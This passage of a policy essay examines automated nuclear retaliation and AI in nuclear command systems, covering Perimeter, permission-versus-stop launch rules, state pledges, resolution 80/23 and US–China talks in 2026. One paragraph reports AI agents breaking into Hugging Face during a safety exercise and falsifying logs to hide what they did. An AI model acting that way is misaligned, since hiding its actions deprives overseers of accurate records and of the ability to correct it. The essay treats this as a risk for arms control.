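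Most accounts say that Perimeter is kept switched off in peacetime. This prevents an automatic launch on an ordinary day, but a government would switch such a system on in a crisis, when a mistaken launch is already much more likely. Brack can create the crisis and then refuse to hold talks until the government switches the system off. An authorisation that lapsed after a day unless leaders renewed it would at least stop the system from staying on after tensions had eased.

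Launch notification and hotlines are the oldest diplomatic safeguards. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in 1963 and, in 1988, to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the launch and impact areas. Such notification would spoil Brack's campaign of unexplained test rockets, since every unannounced launch would break the agreement. It does not protect against spoofed sensors, and a notice helps little if it doesn't reach the radar crews, as happened in 1995.

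A hotline lets an accused government deny responsibility for a false-flag attack or admit an accident within minutes. A bare denial proves little, so the caller needs to offer something the other side can check, such as the path of a stray missile or an order grounding its bombers.

### Permission to launch and the power to stop

People can control an automated system in two ways. A rule may require someone's permission before anything fires, or the machine may begin a launch that someone can stop before the missiles leave. Both might be called human control, but if that person is dead, cut off or unable to decide, the first system does not fire and the second does.

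Suppose the responsible officer is in contact with the system 90 per cent of the time and, when in contact, judges an alarm correctly 95 per cent of the time.

| | Launch needs permission | Launch proceeds unless stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Launch after a false alarm | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| Launch after a real attack | 85.5% | 95.5% |
| Launch after a false alarm, with communications cut | 0% | 100% |
| Launch after a real attack, with communications cut | 0% | 100% |

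When communications are working, a system that launches unless someone stops it is about three times as likely to launch by mistake as one that needs permission. It is also somewhat more certain to retaliate, but a far smaller chance of retaliation was already enough to deter Brack from seizing the island.

The last two rows matter more for leverage. If Arden's system needs permission to launch, Brack can prevent retaliation by cutting off the people who could give it. If the system launches unless someone stops it, a third state that wants a war can fake an alarm and jam the stop order. Arden can reduce the first danger by letting several separated commanders give permission after an attack, though this adds people who might make a mistake. The second danger is harder to reduce, because if the system cancels the launch when the link fails, Brack can prevent retaliation by cutting the link.

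The power to stop a launch also expires once the missiles leave their silos, so the officer would have only minutes to notice the alarm, doubt it and act. If the officer hesitates too long, the missiles launch. But if the rule requires the officer's permission to launch, the same hesitation keeps them in their silos.

A stop button also makes Arden harder to coerce, because Brack would have to frighten Arden's leaders into pressing it, whereas under a permission rule Brack only has to make them hesitate. This is a real advantage, the one Schelling saw in commitment, but Arden gains it by letting the system launch when its leaders are in doubt. For nuclear weapons, the advantage is not worth that risk unless Arden lacks a secure second-strike force, and even then Arden may do better to build one.

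### What states have promised

The United States, Britain and France have made the broadest pledge by nuclear-armed states. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, they promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice. That year's US Nuclear Posture Review used similar language, and a British policy paper promised human political control of Britain's nuclear weapons regardless of how the country used AI.

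These texts do not specify which actions are critical or how much a person must do to be involved. An operator could satisfy the wording by watching a screen while software merges the sensor data, rates the threat and ranks the options. Shanahan points out that the 2022 working paper does not mention AI. He also notes that an early draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI included the same sentence about nuclear weapons, but the published version does not mention them.

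The US–China statement of 16 November 2024 is narrower and does not cover warning, intelligence or advice. In the White House wording, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point, which matters because China had long resisted nuclear arms talks. The statement does not specify whether a person must authorise a launch or whether the power to stop one would be enough.

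The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, includes a provision that AI must not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's nuclear decisions. Under this principle, a person must approve the action, rather than merely be able to stop it. However, the provision is a statement of policy, and it barely addresses how software may shape the information the President receives. A bill introduced in 2023, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have denied federal money for launches without meaningful human control, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

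The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December as resolution 80/23, goes furthest, calling for human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, whether or not they use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines explaining how they will maintain that control and oversight and ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution is not legally binding.

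At the United Nations, 118 states voted in favour, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

A country could vote against the resolution and still support human control. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), given also on behalf of Britain and the United States, objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the possible benefits of AI, but repeated the three countries' pledge. This is evidence that the Trump administration had not abandoned the pledge. However, Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024. The American delegation said it feared a path towards "centralized control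 over a critical technology".

Russia has made no public pledge like those of the three Western nuclear-weapon states, and its position is harder to establish. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, published by the Singaporean research school RSIS, reports that Russia considered it premature for the General Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. Russia's published nuclear doctrine gives the decision on nuclear use to the President but does not explain what Perimeter may do if he is dead.

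According to RSIS, Pakistan complained that the resolution overlooked differences in how nuclear states manage their systems and what they disclose. In October 2026, India's delegate told the Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

North Korea has moved in the opposite direction with its 2022 law on nuclear forces, which says that if an attack endangers their command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately". This may refer to orders that officers already hold rather than to a computer, and nobody outside the country can tell which. It is still the closest any current nuclear state has come to openly declaring an automatic threat, and its obvious purpose is to deter an attack on the leadership. An adversary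 who believed it would have to worry that North Korea might mistake a cyberattack or a strike on an ordinary military headquarters for an attack on its nuclear command system.

The table compares the main commitments.

| Commitment | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge, 2022, repeated 2025 | Actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision | Which actions are critical, and what counts as involvement |
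| US–China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, intelligence and advice |
| US defence authorisation act, 2024 | Human action in carrying out the President's decision | Most of what happens before he decides |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | All of NC3 | No legal force, and no support from nuclear-armed states |

### What is known about AI in warning systems

Public evidence about current programmes is mostly American and mostly concerns warning and analysis. Agahi reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software to combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources and find connections analysts might miss. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was likely to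 be a missile.

Software of this kind could have helped with several past alarms. Agahi also mentions AI that looks for unusual sensor readings and recognises a faulty instrument, which is roughly what SAC needed in June 1980. However, an adversary could exploit a filter that discards false tracks. If Brack learned which combinations of speed and altitude the software ignored, it could try to make a real missile fit them. Keeping the discarded tracks visible to operators would help, but it would give them more to look at during a crisis.

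Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was still working on some nuclear uses, such as protecting NC3 against cyberattack, but it was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to people.

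Shanahan wrote later that year that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or into its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. This claim is in tension with Cotton's testimony and the cybersecurity work, probably because they draw the boundary of NC3 differently. The US Air Force alone owns more than a hundred NC3 systems, and many other systems feed information into them. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, a modest rule that would cover a use of AI the launch pledges do not address.

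Much less is public about other countries. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites Lora Saalman, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who saw signs in early 2026 that the United States and China were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. A government can do this without breaking the 2024 statement, as long as a person still makes the final decision.

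### The diplomacy of 2026

Broad multilateral talks achieved little in 2026. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026), so it produced no agreed commitment on AI. A UN exchange on military AI in Geneva in June focused mostly on conventional war, though Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports that many participants insisted that humans make decisions about nuclear use.

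In November, talks on autonomous weapons ended with a promise of further discussions within two years. According to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), about 100 countries had supported regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. Those talks concern conventional weapons, so even a treaty might not have covered nuclear launch. Mexico's foreign minister said in La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026) that the country is still promoting a rule that AI must never decide on the use of weapons of mass destruction.

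The United States and China made more progress in talks with each other. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", the administration's term for talks on AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. China said in its own account of the meeting that AI must stay under human control. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither arrangement includes enforcement or verification. It treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other.

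The planned US-China AI incident channel could be valuable if an AI system broke into a nuclear command network. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says news of such an incident should quickly reach both leaders. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, adds that each government would first need its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would have to agree on when to notify each other.

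An explanation given over this channel may be hard to support with evidence. VOA reports that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If a similar system entered Arden's warning network from Brack, Brack's leaders might not know what it had done. They might also have ordered the intrusion themselves and blame a machine because it is convenient.

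Sisson and Fudan University's Tianjiao Jiang have proposed limits that would apply before any such call. According to The Straits Times, Sisson wants to let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3. Jiang wants to ban AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems, and to create a dedicated military hotline. Limiting attacks on NC3 would be especially useful because it would weaken one motive for automating retaliation.

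In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement from the meeting. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Until one of them publishes a text, it is safer to treat the reported agreement as Bessent's description of a conversation.

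### Can anyone check?

None of these pledges has an inspection system, and software would be hard to inspect because it is easy to change and hard to connect to a particular weapon. Inspectors could more easily check the procedures around it, for example by watching a launch drill, confirming that separate crews have to act, or visiting a command post to see whether people or software pass on the order. But a rival would also learn something from each visit about how to interfere, which is one reason to expect governments to refuse.

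States need to agree on definitions before inspections can begin. Jiang proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the same words for different degrees of automation. "AI" also needs a careful definition. RSIS defines AI in NC3 as systems trained on large datasets, not systems that follow prewritten rules. A ban using this definition would not cover a system like Perimeter, which could launch without any AI. Resolution 80/23 avoids this problem by covering all of NC3, and a treaty should do the same.

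A ban on automated retaliation has some value even if it can't be verified. A state that automates retaliation to frighten its rivals has to tell them about it, which would mean admitting that it had broken its promise. But a state that wants the system for its own reassurance, as Soviet leaders reportedly wanted Perimeter, could cheat safely, because the system works just as well in secret. Pledges are least reliable for such a state, since it fears losing its leaders in a first strike and has the most reason to doubt that others are keeping the rule.
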